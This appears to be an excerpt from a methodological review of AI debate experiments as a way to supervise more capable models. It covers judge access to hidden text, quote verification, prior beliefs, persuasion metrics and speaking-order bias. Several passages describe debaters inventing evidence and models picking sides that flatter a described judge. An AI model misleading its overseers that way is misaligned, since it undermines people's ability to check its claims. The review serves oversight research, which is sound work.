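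Kenton and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion from the same experiment. If quotes alone work better than quotes with arguments, most of the judge's accuracy may come from the quote checker, and people supervising a more capable AI may not have one. This is a fair criticism of the accuracy figures, though even with quotes alone, two opponents were still competing through the passages they chose. Khan and colleagues accept part of the criticism and limit their results to setups where debaters can provide verified evidence.

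Human judges also rely on quotations. Of the 16 who returned a questionnaire to Khan and colleagues, 81% said they mostly used the quotes to decide.

### Two null results and a gain

Before language models were used as debaters, researchers tested debates written by people on the same kind of questions, with conflicting results. Parrish and colleagues twice found no benefit from arguments, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found a clear benefit. The most obvious difference between the studies is the judges' access to the story.

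Parrish and colleagues began with single arguments in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). Writers who had read a story argued for one answer in at most 500 characters and picked one to three short passages, or "snippets", to support it. Judges had 90 seconds with the entire story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets, and some saw the story, snippets, and arguments. Judges who had snippets could click on one to go to its place in the story.

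In the two-turn study, other writers added counter-arguments. The judges could again read the story, now for up to five minutes per judgement, and they always saw the snippets. They could also abstain. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judges never read the story and saw only the arguments and the short quotes that the debaters chose to reveal.

| Experiment | What the judge could read | Correct verdicts |
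|---|---|---|
| One turn | Story for 90 seconds | 68.0% |
| One turn | Story for 90 seconds, with snippets | 73.3% |
| One turn | Story for 90 seconds, with snippets and arguments | 71.7% |
| Two turns | Story for up to five minutes, with snippets | 74.8% |
| Two turns | The same, with arguments | 72.8% |
| Two turns | The same, with arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, consultancy | One side's arguments and quotes, no story | 74% |
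| Michael and colleagues, debate | Both sides' arguments and quotes, no story | 84% |

(The one-turn figures cover about half of that study's questions, those with an incorrect option that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. The three conditions came out in the same order on the rest. The two-turn figures are for judges with only a weak incentive to abstain, and the differences between them are not statistically significant.)

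The judges' access to evidence could well explain the null results. A judge with the story and a set of clickable snippets can look for the answer and ignore the arguments, and some did. In a survey of 91 judges after the one-turn experiment, 21 said they had mistrusted the arguments and either stopped using them or never used them. These 21 were about as accurate as the judges who used the arguments, but judges who said they had read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't.

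But these judges had too little time to use their full access to the stories. At about 250 words a minute, a person reads fewer than 400 words in 90 seconds, and the stories had about 5,000. Judges with only the story were wrong on roughly a third of the questions, so arguments could still improve their accuracy substantially.

The studies also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments improve on the story and snippets alone, while Michael and colleagues asked whether debate improves on consultancy, where a single expert may hide the decisive passage. Their answers are compatible because debate can beat consultancy by 10 points and still add nothing for a reader who already has well-chosen passages from both sides. Khan and colleagues' quotes-only result suggests that this happens.

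The debates differed too. In the one-turn study the arguments didn't respond to each other, and in the two-turn study each side replied only once. Michael and colleagues attribute their better result to longer, more flexible and more interactive debates. When they used GPT-4 as the debater, with the story still hidden, debate no longer helped. So even when the story is hidden, debate helps only if the debaters are good enough to find and use the right evidence.

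Access probably explains part of the difference, because a judge who can't read the story needs the debaters. These studies can't show how large that part is. To measure it, an experimenter would have to give the same transcripts to two groups of judges and let only one group read the story.

In the one-turn study, each additional snippet raised the rate at which judges chose an answer by 4.2 percentage points when they also saw the arguments and by 2.8 points when they saw only the snippets. Ten more words of argument raised it by 1.2 points. Some of the extra snippets may have been good evidence, but a debater who can add quotations freely can probably gain votes through their number as well as their content. Limiting quotations per turn would control for their number, just as a word limit controls for length.

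### Questions with no hidden text

Kenton and colleagues varied the judge's access across sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. This text was a story in QuALITY, a Wikipedia article in a set of yes-or-no questions, and an expert's explanation of the correct answer in a version of GPQA (a set of very hard science questions). Five other text-only sets, including school mathematics, logic puzzles and the ordinary version of GPQA, had no such text to withhold from the judge.

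When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B benefited from debate, though none did as well as when it read the article itself. Most of this benefit disappeared on tasks that had no article to hide.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the debaters' Elo ratings were closer together on these questions because judges depend less on debaters when they have the same information. A judge who settles some debates from what it can read or already knows, whatever the debaters write, narrows the ratings just as a guessing judge does. Since each debater argues for both answers to every question, it wins half of those debates. Take a debater with a 200-point lead, or an underlying win rate of 76%, before a judge who settles 80% of debates this way:

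0.2 × 76% + 0.8 × 50% = 55.2%

That corresponds to a lead of only 36 points. Ratings alone therefore can't distinguish a confused judge from a well-informed one, but accuracy can. If the ratings are close together and the judge does well without a debate, the experimenters probably gave the judge too much evidence for their purpose. If the judge does badly with or without a debate, it is probably too weak.

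Comparing the two groups of questions doesn't isolate the effect of access, because mathematics differs from science fiction in many other ways. Even comparing the two versions of GPQA doesn't isolate it. The judge sees the same question and answers in both, but the debaters in one version also have an explanation that tells them which answer is correct. Better-informed debaters could raise accuracy even if the gap in access between them and the judge had no effect.

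### Evidence for both sides, or rebuttal?

In a debate, the judge sees evidence chosen by both sides, and also each side's reply to the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the two. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about QuALITY stories, and trained another copy to win as a consultant. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on verdicts by people. It never saw the stories. They then compared debate with three kinds of consultancy:

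| Setup | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in two separate sessions | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's confidence from the two sessions, which helps when the judge agrees too easily. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer an 80% chance after hearing the consultant who argues for it, and a 30% chance after hearing the consultant who argues for the incorrect answer. In single consultancy, this judge sides with each consultant and is right half the time. In ensembled consultancy, the average for the correct answer is (80 + 30)/2 = 55%, so the verdict is right.

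Debate has a 9-percentage-point advantage over single consultancy. Four of those points appear once the judge has seen a case for each answer, and another three once it can compare the cases directly. Neither consultant has seen the other's argument at that stage, so rebuttal can account for at most the remaining two points. The judge was just as accurate when the researchers cut debates from two turns to one, which left no opportunity for rebuttal.

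Even the last two points may come from the debaters showing the judge more of the story, rather than from rebuttal. The debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had trained to win alone, which changed how they used evidence. Over training, the debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story, while the consultants came to quote 70% fewer, although the consultants' trend was barely significant.

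The result is stronger evidence about these debaters than about rebuttal in general. Arnesen and colleagues note that either the debaters failed to rebut each other properly or the judge made no use of their rebuttals. An eight-billion-parameter model may not be very good at finding flaws in arguments, and a better model might benefit more from a second turn.

Studies of human judges' mistakes also point to missing evidence as the main problem. Khan and colleagues examined 161 wrong verdicts, each of which could have several causes. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the incorrect answer. In 67% of the debate errors, the debater with the correct answer chose quotes poorly, while a failure to answer the opponent's arguments played a part in only 26%. In a study with human debaters, Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the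 consultancy errors to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence and 46% of the debate errors to mistakes by the honest debater.

In experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with consultants 72% of the time before any fine-tuning. Part of a consultant's win rate therefore comes from the judge's tendency to agree when it has seen only one side, rather than from the consultant's persuasiveness.

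### Does a hidden passage stand in for a gap in reasoning?

Researchers hide a story from the judge to imitate a future in which AI systems know more than the people who supervise them. Kenton and colleagues object that this setup is artificial because future systems may also be better at mathematics, logic and other skills, and a person can't make up for a lack of skill by reading a quotation. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work.

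Judges seem to make different mistakes when no evidence is hidden from them. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged incorrectly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, even though it could see all the evidence and the debater with the correct answer had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's reasoning. Skill at choosing quotes from stories might give a debater no advantage with such a judge.

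The objection matters less if the aim is to learn what access itself does. Hiding the passage changes only what the judge can see. The same model can argue and judge, so a difference in ability isn't confused with a difference in information. The experimenter can also show the judge the passage to get the expert baseline directly. A judge's reasoning can't be improved in the same isolated way, because substituting a stronger model also changes the judge's preferences and biases. Khan and colleagues add that, in practice, hiding the passage lets the strongest available model serve as the judge.

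The method is sound, but its results on stories may not extend to reasoning. Testing a claim about persuading a less capable judge requires debaters that are more capable than the judge, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments on code and logic puzzles. Khan and colleagues expect that other fields would need other kinds of checkable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. Some of the information a model has learned may have no source it can quote.

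### Choosing a level of access

For ranking debaters, it is usually best to show the judge arguments with verified quotes. The judge relies on the debaters for evidence, so differences between them affect the results, and inventing evidence rarely helps a debater win. The score measures how well a model selects and presents genuine passages to a reader who can't see the rest of the text. Running the same debaters again, with the judge seeing only their quotes, shows which of these two skills matters more. If the debaters' order and the gaps between their scores hardly change, the score mostly reflects selection.

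Showing the judge arguments without quotes from the source suits a study of deception, or of readers who can't look anything up. The score then includes whatever a debater gains by making things up, so the experimenter has to compare the transcripts with the source afterwards to tell which wins came from invention and which from honest argument.

Full access is a more demanding test because the model has to change the verdict of a judge who could check its claims. It also requires many more debates. At a win rate of 76%, about 15 independent debates are enough for a 95% margin of error that excludes an even split, but at 55.2%, the figure in the example above, it takes about 360. A win rate near 50% from a smaller experiment is weak evidence about whether the two debaters differ. The time limit also matters with human judges, since someone with 90 seconds can't read most of a 5,000-word story.

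Whatever level of access the experimenters choose, they should also have the same judge answer the questions without a debate, once with the text and once without it. If the two accuracies are close, hiding the text puts the judge at little disadvantage, and the debaters may have little effect on its verdicts.

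## Measuring what the judge believed before the debate

When a judge picks a debater's answer, the debater may have persuaded the judge, or the judge may have preferred that answer from the start. In the second case, the debater at most kept the opponent from changing the judge's mind. To tell the two cases apart, experimenters need to know what the judge would have answered before reading any arguments.

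Using stories the judge can't read reduces this problem because the judge knows nothing about the events in them. But the 48% accuracy of the naive judge used by Khan and colleagues shows only that it couldn't tell which answers were correct. It may have favored one answer on each question because of the wording and been right about half the time. Judges start with much stronger opinions on vaccines or moral dilemmas.

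### Counting switches

Suppose a judge picks an answer before and after each of N debates. A switch towards debater D means that the judge first picked the opponent's answer and then picked D's. A switch away from D is the reverse. Then

net change for D = (switches towards D − switches away from D) / N

This equals D's win rate minus the share of debates in which the judge picked D's answer beforehand. In an invented example, debaters P and Q each argue 100 debates, before different judges, and each wins 60% of them:

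| | Debater P | Debater Q |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the debater's answer beforehand | 60 | 40 |
| Switches towards the debater's answer | 10 | 25 |
| Switches away from it | 10 | 5 |
| Judge picks the debater's answer afterwards | 60 | 60 |
| Net change | 0 points | +20 points |

Q changed the judge's mind in 25 of the 60 debates that began against it, or 42%. P did so in 10 of the 40 that began against it, or 25%. P may still have argued well, since keeping 35 of the 60 debates that began in its favour takes some skill against a strong opponent. Like a win rate, the net change compares a debater with its opponent.

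Reporting the switches in each direction separately is useful. A net change of zero can mean that the judge never switched, perhaps because it ignored the debates, or that it switched 30 times each way.

Random verdicts can also look like persuasion. If P starts at 60% and Q at 40%, a judge who ignores the debate and guesses will pick each answer about half the time, so P will seem to lose 10 points and Q to gain 10. Experimenters can estimate this shift by asking the judge twice with no debate in between.

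There is also a ceiling effect, because a judge can't switch to an answer it already holds. P could gain at most 40 points and Q at most 60. The percentages above divide each debater's switches by the number of debates in which the judge initially disagreed with that debater. This corrects for the number of opportunities but not for their difficulty. If a judge already agrees with P on most questions, the remaining ones may be those on which P's answer is hardest to defend.

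Having the debaters swap answers and debate again partly corrects for the judge's prior beliefs, because both debaters then start at 50% on average. But if the judge strongly prefers one answer, win rates still move towards 50%, and the correction fails when debaters choose which answer to defend.

Counting switches also ignores changes in confidence. A judge who goes from 55% to 95% confidence in an answer hasn't switched, while one who goes from 49% to 51% has. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes a graded alternative, a benchmark called ConvinceMe, in which juror models assess a statement before and after reading another model's argument for it. The score for one juror is

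± ½ × [KL(after, M) + KL(before, M)], where M = ½ × (before + after)

The sign is positive if belief in the statement rose. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, a rise from 40% to 60% scores 0.029 and a rise from 80% to 100% scores 0.108. Because a 20-point rise scores almost four times as much when it ends at 100%, studies should report the raw beliefs along with the score.

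### Asking a separate judge or the same one

When the judges are people, using a separate group as the naive baseline only lets the experimenter compare groups. If 40% of the baseline group and 60% of the group that saw the debate pick Q's answer, the net change is 20 percentage points. But the experimenter can't tell whether the debate moved 25% of judges to Q's answer and 5% away from it, or moved 20% to it and none away.

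A model judge's baseline may include memorized answers. If the story was in its training data, the judge may answer correctly before the debate, which leaves little room for the debater defending that answer to persuade it. Or the judge may recall the story only when a debater quotes a passage, and the resulting change in its answer would look like persuasion by argument.

Asking the same judge before and after the debate shows whether its answer changed, but giving a first answer may make the judge more likely to stick to it. A person may not want to look inconsistent, and a model may still have its earlier answer in the text it reads. In an illustrative case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two model judges assessed the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had first received a false warning attributed to an expert scored the migration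 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. This single case is only indirect evidence that judges stick to their first answers, because the warning wasn't the judge's own answer.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) examines how further interaction can change a decision that a model judge has already made. Asking the judge about the same answer a second time could therefore be enough to change its decision.

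An experimenter can avoid both problems with model judges. Asking the question in one session and showing the debate in another keeps the model from seeing its first answer, and repeating each session several times reduces the noise. Human judges can't be made to forget their first answer, but the experimenter can ask a random half of them beforehand and compare the final verdicts of the two halves. If those who answered early end up closer to their group's starting position, commitment to the first answer is a likely reason.

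### Judges with strong views on COVID-19 and climate change

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose factual claims on which many judges already had opinions. They recruited people in the United States and grouped them as mainstream or sceptical, based for COVID-19 on their beliefs about the origin of the virus and whether vaccines and masks work. Each judge assessed claims after either a debate between two AI advisers or consultancy with one.

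People were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the two topics. On COVID-19 claims, the advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. Both figures compare debate with consultancy, so they don't measure the share of judges who changed their minds.

The difference between the two groups is uncertain. In consultancy, mainstream judges' odds of a correct verdict were 0.70 times those of sceptical judges (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.10). In debate, the ratio was 1.10 (0.71 to 1.71). The test of whether debate changed the gap between the groups gave p = 0.13. Mainstream judges may have gained more from debate mainly because they did worse in consultancy, but the data are also compatible with equal gains for both groups.

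To create language-model judges, the researchers gave GPT-4o personas that matched the human participants in age, education, politics, other characteristics and beliefs about COVID-19. The debaters were all copies of GPT-4o, and in one version they could read the judge's persona and adapt to it. Two models also judged without personas.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that debaters could read | 78.5% |
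| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from debaters | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

All five kinds of judge did better with debate than with consultancy, and Qwen2.5-7B gained the most, 19 points. Letting debaters read the persona made a difference of only about one point.

In consultancy, personas also raised how often GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the person it imitated, from 52.2%, about chance, to 64.7%. In debate, agreement was 67.9% without personas and 66.1% with them. A judge's starting beliefs may matter less once the judge has read both sides, which would also fit the smaller gap between human groups in debate. One possible reason is that debaters presented conflicting evidence on 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants.

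Personas are an imperfect way to give a judge beliefs. They made GPT-4o more than 7 points more accurate after a debate, even though some of them included sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. That would be a strange result if the personas had changed only what GPT-4o believed, so they probably also changed how it read or weighed the arguments. When an experiment varies beliefs through personas, we therefore can't attribute every change in the verdicts to belief.

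### When agreement passes for persuasiveness

Some experimenters have a model rate how persuasive an argument is rather than pick a winner. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such ratings depend on what the judge already believes. Their dataset contains 27,756 arguments for opposing positions on 1,263 claims. The 15 models they tested rated persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

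The simplest test used a claim and its negation with no argument for either. The judge rated "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7 and rated the same sentence with "cannot" 6. Human raters gave both sentences 1, since neither offers any evidence.

Among the models with published figures, the average gap between ratings of a negated harmful claim and the original under one prompt ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. For misinformation, the gap reached 3.4 points. None of the four prompts removed it, including one that told the judge to rate rhetoric regardless of agreement. Explicit instructions to be independent widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions.

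One possible defense of these judges is that true statements really are more persuasive than false ones. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues trained OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, on 1,002 documents praising Dr. Soriel Anvik, an invented person about whom nothing is true or false outside the documents. After training, the model's rating for the bare statement that Anvik is honest rose from 1 to 6, while its rating for one strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. These are extreme cases, and on average, ratings rose about 1.2 points for simple praise and fell about 1.1 for strong criticism. Training on 836 critical documents had the reverse effect.

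This is good evidence that beliefs acquired in training can change persuasion ratings, whether or not those beliefs are true. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a judge not trained on hundreds of documents about the topic.

Ordinary training can change the gap too. Tulu-3 8B's gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after supervised fine-tuning, rose to 3.29 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and fell to 3.14 after a final training stage. Two versions of the same judge model can therefore give different persuasion scores to the same text.

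The researchers also had seven models score debates in which both speeches had the same structure. The debater with the true answer scored higher by an average of 2.22 points under Gemma-2-9B, 2.05 under GPT-4o mini and 0.36 under OLMo-3 7B on harmful stereotypes. Asking OLMo to explain its reasoning raised its gap to 2.86. A preference for the true answer can make a judge more accurate but its scores a worse measure of persuasiveness, because the debater with the true answer gains points without arguing any better.

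To see how the judges justified high ratings, the researchers sorted the reasoning that eight models wrote about bare assertions that had received at least 5 points into three failure modes. In 1% of cases, the judge cited specific studies that weren't in the argument. In 11%, it appealed vaguely to experts or scientific consensus. In the remaining 88%, it acknowledged that the argument lacked evidence but still justified a high rating, often because the claim was generally accepted.

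The 88% is a share of these failures, not of all ratings. It also doesn't prove that the judge used the missing evidence in its decision, since a model's written reasoning may not describe how it arrived at a score. A written explanation that mentions a weakness in an argument is poor evidence that the rating took that weakness into account. Most of the models with published results are small, and the size of the effect in the strongest current models is still unknown.

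### The debater's belief and the judge's belief

A debater may also argue better for an answer it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed correct answer. They asked four models 300 questions, five times each, and took each model's most common answer to a question as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

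With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, all four debaters had higher Elo ratings in simultaneous debates when they argued for their own belief, and the models also won more often in consultancy when they did. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't believe may lead to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people.

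The debaters may also have won when arguing for their own beliefs because the judge shared them. The researchers didn't measure the judge's beliefs beforehand, but found that it tended to choose the same answer to a question regardless of who argued for it. Agreement was 77.7% in consultancy, 85.9% in sequential debate and 84.5% in simultaneous debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a great deal, but it could also mean that one answer was easier to defend.

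An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a debater's belief has no influence on how well it argues, and the judge picks the answer it already preferred in 85% of debates. If debater and judge agree on 80% of questions, a debater arguing for its own belief wins

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 15% = 71%

When the debater argues against its own belief, it wins only 29% of debates. The results would suggest that the debater's belief had a strong effect, although it had none.

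To separate the two, the experimenter has to measure both the debater's belief and the judge's initial belief, then compare debates where the judge started with the same belief. In the example, a debater defending an answer that the judge initially rejected wins 15% of the time, whether or not the debater believes the answer. If it won 30% of the time with answers it believed and 15% with answers it didn't, the debater's belief would be a better explanation, provided the questions were equally difficult.

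Carro and colleagues also studied what debaters do when they expect the judge to disagree. Before sequential debates and consultancies, they described to the model a judge likely to oppose its belief, then let the model choose a side. For instance, a model that had put duty above retribution was told that the judge was vindictive. Models often switched to the side that suited the description, but rarely departed from their own beliefs when they were given no description.

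The actual judge never received these personas and had instructions to remain objective. The experiment therefore shows how a description of the judge affects which side a debater chooses, but not how a judge with those beliefs would decide. If the description were accurate, a debater could win more often by choosing the side the judge already favored, without changing the judge's mind.

### Eliciting beliefs and recognizing prior agreement

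The procedure Carro and colleagues used for debaters also works for judges. Before the debate, the experimenter asks each question several times with different wording and answer orders, and records both the judge's answer and confidence. If the answer changes with the wording, it is better to record that the judge has no clear belief than to assign one. Discarding such questions, as Carro and colleagues did, gives cleaner categories but also removes questions on which a judge might be easiest to persuade.

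The prompt should specify whose belief the model is to report. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares two prompts for deciding whether a reply would change the mind of the person who wrote a post. The model either plays that person or predicts their reaction as an outside observer. Both kinds of prediction can be checked against human labels. If a model often reports a change of mind when the person had none, its reported changes will exaggerate how persuasive debaters are to people.

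Experimenters can also track belief during the debate. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, followed the stated beliefs of six models over several turns of persuasion. Experimenters could find when a debate judge switched sides by starting a separate session for each round and giving it the transcript up to that point, which avoids asking the same session repeatedly.

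Some preferences show up only across many questions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of legal decisions, checks whether a model judge systematically favours particular parties. This check is especially useful for hard legal questions, where there is no correct answer to compare the judge's decision with.

A persuasion score mostly reflects prior agreement if the winner depends much more on the judge's answer before the debate than on who is arguing. For example, a debater might win 95% of debates when the judge already agreed with it and 5% when the judge disagreed. Its overall win rate would then depend almost entirely on which answers it defended.

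Another check could use bare assertions like those in the work of Zahraei and colleagues. The experimenter replaces each debater's speeches with a single sentence stating that debater's answer, then asks for a new verdict. If almost all verdicts stay the same, the full arguments had little net effect. This could also happen when the debaters are evenly matched and their arguments cancel out, so the check is more informative when one debater is clearly more skilled.

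## Balancing speaking order and answer position

A judge with no opinion on a question can still favour an answer because its debater spoke first or because the prompt labels it "A". This bias raises a debater's win rate just as skill would, though it has nothing to do with the arguments. Experimenters can cancel most of its effect by swapping the speaking order or the answer labels, depending on which causes the bias, and asking for another verdict.

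### Four advantages that look alike

In a typical transcript, Debater A defends answer A, writes first and appears first on the page. If it wins, at least four things besides its skill could have helped: its name, its answer's label, writing first and appearing first on the page.

| Possible advantage | How it could help | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Answer label | The judge prefers "A" to "B", or "1" to "2" | Exchange the labels and leave the speeches where they are |
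| Place in the transcript | The judge gives more weight to what it reads first, or last | Exchange the order in which the speeches appear |
| Turn order during the debate | A debater who writes later can answer the newest argument, and may have the last word | Have both debaters write each round simultaneously |
| The answer itself | One answer has better evidence, or the judge already believed it | Exchange the assigned answers and run a new debate |

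The order in which debaters speak is easy to confuse with the order in which the judge reads their speeches. In a simultaneous debate, neither debater can reply within the round, but the judge still has to read one speech before the other. In Rahman and colleagues' human study, for instance, every round went from debater A to debater B to the judge. With a fixed order, a preference for the earlier speaker roughly cancels out of judge accuracy only if debater A defends the true answer about half the time.

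When swapping answer labels, the experimenter also has to change them inside the speeches, because a debater may write that "answer B ignores the timeline". The two answers often appear twice in a judge's prompt. Carro and colleagues' judge read a list of the two positions before the transcript, so the order of that list also needs to be swapped.

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge debates. Both models favoured the second of two candidate responses and tended to pick the side that spoke last. Their verdicts also changed with the labels used, especially labels that suggest a number or a sequence. Both models are long out of date, so the direction of these preferences is now mostly of historical interest, but the study shows that one judge can have several of them at once.

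### One debater, two orders

Suppose a debater wins 70% of its debates against one opponent when it speaks first and 46% when it speaks second, with everything else balanced, including the assigned answers.

balanced win rate = (70% + 46%) / 2 = 58%

A win rate of 58% corresponds to a lead of about 56 Elo points. An experimenter who ran only the first order would report a lead of 147 points, and one who ran only the second would report a deficit of 28. They would disagree about which debater is more persuasive, although neither made a mistake in the arithmetic. (Averaging the two ratings gives about 60 points instead of 56, because the Elo scale isn't linear in win rates. It is better to average the win rates and convert once.)

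The opponent also wins more often when it speaks first (54%) than when it speaks second (30%). Each debater's win rate when speaking first is 12 percentage points above its balanced rate, which is the usual sign of an order effect.

It helps to look at the verdicts in pairs as well. In this invented breakdown, the judge decides each of 100 questions once in each order:

| Result for the debater | Questions |
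|---|---|
| Wins in both orders | 40 |
| Wins only when it speaks first | 30 |
| Wins only when it speaks second | 6 |
| Loses in both orders | 24 |

The winner changed with the speaking order on 36 questions. The first speaker won in both orders on 30 of them and the second speaker on 6, which suggests that the judge prefers whoever speaks first. If the judge had only been unsure, each would have won about 18.

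Balancing stops this preference from favouring either debater, but the preference still pulls the win rate towards 50%, as guessing does, because each of the 36 questions counts as half a win. On the other 64 questions, the debater won 40 times, or 62.5%. A judge who always picked the first speaker would give every debater a balanced win rate of exactly 50%. Swapping the speaking order would reveal this bias, but repeating the same prompt would not.

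Dropping the 36 questions and reporting 62.5% would be a mistake, because the debaters were probably most evenly matched on those questions.

A judge's confidence is also a poor guide to which verdicts depend on order. Khan and colleagues found that 25% of the verdicts that reversed after a swap had been given with more than 98% confidence, so an experimenter who kept only the most confident verdicts would have kept many of these. They also found that position bias varied between their judging models, which means that a correction measured with one judge can't be applied to another.

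### What can be exchanged after the debate

In a simultaneous debate, neither speech in a round depends on the other, so the experimenter can swap their order in the transcript and ask the judge again without generating new arguments. Swapping which answer each debater defends does require a new debate.

Carro and colleagues did both in their simultaneous debates. For each question, each pair of debaters argued twice, once with each assignment of answers, and the judge read both transcripts in both orders. That makes four verdicts per pair, or 24 for the six pairs among their four models. A debater's score on a question is the share of the four verdicts it wins. Three patterns show what the exchanges separate, for a debater X and a yes-or-no question:

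| X defends "yes", printed first | X defends "yes", printed second | X defends "no", printed first | X defends "no", printed second | Score | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| win | win | win | win | 1 | X argued better |
| win | win | loss | loss | 0.5 | "Yes" was easier to defend, or the judge already believed it |
| win | loss | win | loss | 0.5 | The judge favours the speech it reads first |

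Any of these patterns could occur by chance on a single question, but over many questions they distinguish a judge that favors a particular answer from one that favors a particular position. The score alone can't distinguish them because it is 0.5 in both cases.

In a sequential debate, the second debater replies to the first. As Carro and colleagues point out, printing the second speech first would put the reply before the argument it answers. To balance speaking order, the experimenter has to run the debate again with the other debater opening. Full balance takes four debates per pair of debaters and question, because either debater can open and either can defend "yes". Speaking order and position in the transcript still change together, so swapping who opens can cancel their combined effect but can't show how much each contributes.

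### Does the second speaker win?

Published results disagree about whether the first or second speaker has an advantage. A model judge favoured the second speaker in Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, but people favoured the first speaker in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). First speakers also had more influence in *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), where a group of models agrees on an answer among themselves. The three studies differ in who decides and in what they held fixed, and two of them have a flaw in how they balanced the order.

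The second speaker can be expected to do well before a judge because it has seen the opponent's newest argument in every round and nobody can rebut its final speech. Carro and colleagues counted how often the second speaker won among 290 sequential debates for each pair of models. If order had no effect, the expected count would be 145, and a count of about 163 (56%) would be unlikely to occur by chance. The count was far above 145 in five of the six pairs, with o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash as the exception.

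However, the opening debater had chosen its answer to suit a judge persona described to it, and the real judge did not have that persona. Openers may therefore often have taken the weaker answer and left the better one to the second speaker.

An invented example shows what this could do. Suppose speaking order has no effect, and the judge picks the answer that both models believe in 80% of debates. If openers choose the other answer 60% of the time, second speakers win

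0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%

which is close to the level that would look significant.

The researchers repeated each debate with the other model speaking first, but that model also chose which answer to defend. When both models chose "yes", the first speaker defended "yes" in both debates, so any weakness in that answer counted against the first speaker twice. When they chose opposite answers, each model defended the same answer in both debates and spoke first once, so differences in skill and in the answers cancel out. Counting second-speaker wins on only those questions would be a much better test of whether speaking second helps.

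The ranking also differed between the formats. GPT-4o was 53 Elo points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash in simultaneous debates, an expected win rate of about 58%, but 6 points behind in sequential debates. The two leading models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, kept their places and nearly the same ratings. GPT-4o may be worse at exploiting or coping with a fixed order of turns, but the way answers were assigned also changed with the format, so the reversal isn't clearly an effect of order.

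### Four detective stories

Liu and colleagues report a large order effect in human judges. Their 369 participants each read one debate about a detective story, but not the story itself, and chose between two accusations, one against the real culprit and one against an innocent rival. The sides took turns through three stages: the facts, the arguments and the rebuttals. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as unnecessary jargon or a logical fallacy, because the study mainly tested whether such devices win votes.

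Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). In the debates without rhetorical devices, they were right 75% and 32% of the time, respectively. The first speaker won 61% of all the debates and 71% of those without devices. At those win rates, speaking first would give a debater a lead of 78 or 154 Elo points, respectively, over an equally skilled opponent.

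But the researchers used only four stories, and within each story the same side always spoke first. Accuracy by story shows why this matters, based on the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | Who spoke first | Correct verdicts | Verdicts for the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | The culprit's accuser | 72% | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | The culprit's accuser | 66% | 66% |
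| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | The rival's accuser | 51% | 49% |
| The Missing Briefcase | The rival's accuser | 29% | 71% |

The correct side spoke first in the top two stories and second in the bottom two, so comparing speaking orders also means comparing different stories. If the culprit was easier to identify in the top two, the result would look the same as a preference for first speakers. Order is therefore still confounded with story, although Liu and colleagues write that their design avoids confounding because the correct side spoke first in half the stories. That split only balances order against correctness overall.

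The small p-value doesn't establish that speaking order mattered, because the calculation counts each of the 369 verdicts as independent evidence about order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the four stories, and there are six ways to choose those two. Even if order made no difference, a random choice would pick the two easiest stories one time in six. With only four stories, adding participants can't lower that probability.

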